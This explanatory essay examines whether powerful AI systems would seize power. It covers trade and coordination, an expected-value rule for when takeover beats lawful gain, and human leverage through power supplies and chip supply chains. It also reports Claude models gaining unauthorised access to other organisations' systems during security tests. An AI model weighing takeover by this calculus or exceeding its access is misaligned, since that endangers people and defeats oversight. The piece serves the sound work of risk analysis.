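If there were several powerful AI systems, people could ally with some of them against others, which could make an attack on people less likely. But having several systems could also make an attack more likely. Bales cites research on war which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many other countries can make it more likely, because each then depends less on any one partner. Similarly, an AI system that could trade with ten others would lose less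 by attacking people.

Trade can also do harm. Critics say rich countries have used the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to control poorer ones, and make a similar complaint about China's Belt and Road lending. An AI system that controlled most of a town's jobs could exert a lot of pressure without weapons.

Some people who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans still think that the systems would gain more by lawful means. The systems could earn money, win legal rights and join existing institutions. Seizing power requires many participants to act together in secret, and they may lose everything if they fail. Humans also disagree about values, but most don't try to overthrow the government.

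The comparison depends on the system's chance of success, q. If L is the value of what it can get lawfully, T the value of a successful takeover and F the value of a failed one, takeover is the better choice when:

qT + (1 − q)F > L

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system and a failed one −50. If the system can get 60 lawfully, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 73%. That threshold falls to 40% if it can get only 10 lawfully. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems rights would work by raising the amount they can get lawfully. Better security would lower a takeover's chance of success.

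Taking the factory by force can yield less than controlling it lawfully. Suppose the business is worth €10 million with its customers, contracts and bank account, while the machines and steel alone are worth €3 million. A system that takes the site by force gets at most the €3 million, because nobody will honour its claim to the rest. Lawful control also preserves the other €7 million, which exists only through people's acceptance.

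This argument gets weaker as the seizure gets larger. A system that took one factory would need suppliers, but a system that controlled the mines, power stations and factories of a whole region might not. It would then lose little if people refused to deal with it.

Coordination might also be easier for AI systems than for human conspirators. A million copies of one model may have very similar aims, and whoever controls them can update all of them at once. They might still fail to cooperate, since copies with different instructions might pursue different goals. But the difficulty of organising human soldiers is weak evidence about how hard it would be to organise copies.

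Comparative advantage also doesn't protect people in every case. It gives an AI system a reason to hire people only if hiring them is a better use of its resources than building more machines. If a machine can do a worker's job for less than it costs to feed and house her, the system may have a use only for her land. Similarly, when English landowners enclosed common fields, some villagers lost the use of the land because the landowners could make more money from sheep than from them.

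Whether AI systems respect the law when breaking it would benefit them therefore depends largely on their aims, which depend on how people train them. Even if AI systems gained most of the world's wealth lawfully, people could still lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Bales concludes that the case for radical human disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants the assumptions that Yudkowsky and others make. They assume, among other things, that AI systems will be much more capable than people, have almost unlimited goals and gain more by force than by cooperation. Bales thinks the existing arguments for such assumptions are speculative, and he is sceptical of a takeover. His judgement of the arguments seems fair overall, though the assumption about capability looks less speculative now than when he wrote.

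### What AI systems still need from people

In December 2026, an AI system that had lost all human cooperation would soon struggle to keep running, because people dig up the fuel, repair the power lines and replace broken equipment in data centres. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that advanced AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives people who want to restrain it considerable leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

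That supply chain limits an AI system's growth more than its immediate survival. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about 59% would still work after five years. The data centre would stop within seconds or minutes if it lost both its grid connection and its backup power. Cutting off the electricity would therefore stop a system that already has a data centre much faster than cutting off new chips, as long as people can reach the switch.

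Robots could eventually remove much of this dependence. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its life, and that large-scale production might bring this below $1. If robots could do all the work of the factory's 100 staff, at 1,700 hours per worker a year, they would cost about $3.1 million a year at $18 an hour and less than $170,000 at under $1 an hour.

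If a robot took three hours to do what a person does in one, the $18 would become $54, and the robot might not manage some repairs at all. Forethought says that building robots that match people at every task would take significant technical progress. The cost estimate is therefore better evidence that companies would quickly buy such robots once they worked than that an AI system could use them to maintain itself now.

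Outside reviewers have judged the immediate danger from current models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review, which METR published in October, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it was not an independent test of the models.

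One reason for caution is that a model can get into real systems before anyone responsible for it notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found these cases afterwards by searching its records, then reported them to those affected. The instructions wrongly stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, so the cases are poor evidence that the models were trying to take control of anything.

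If limited ability is the main protection, it matters how quickly ability is growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI systems that automate research. Faster research wouldn't give the factory's system more diesel, but it could lead sooner to a robot that can do the electricians' work.
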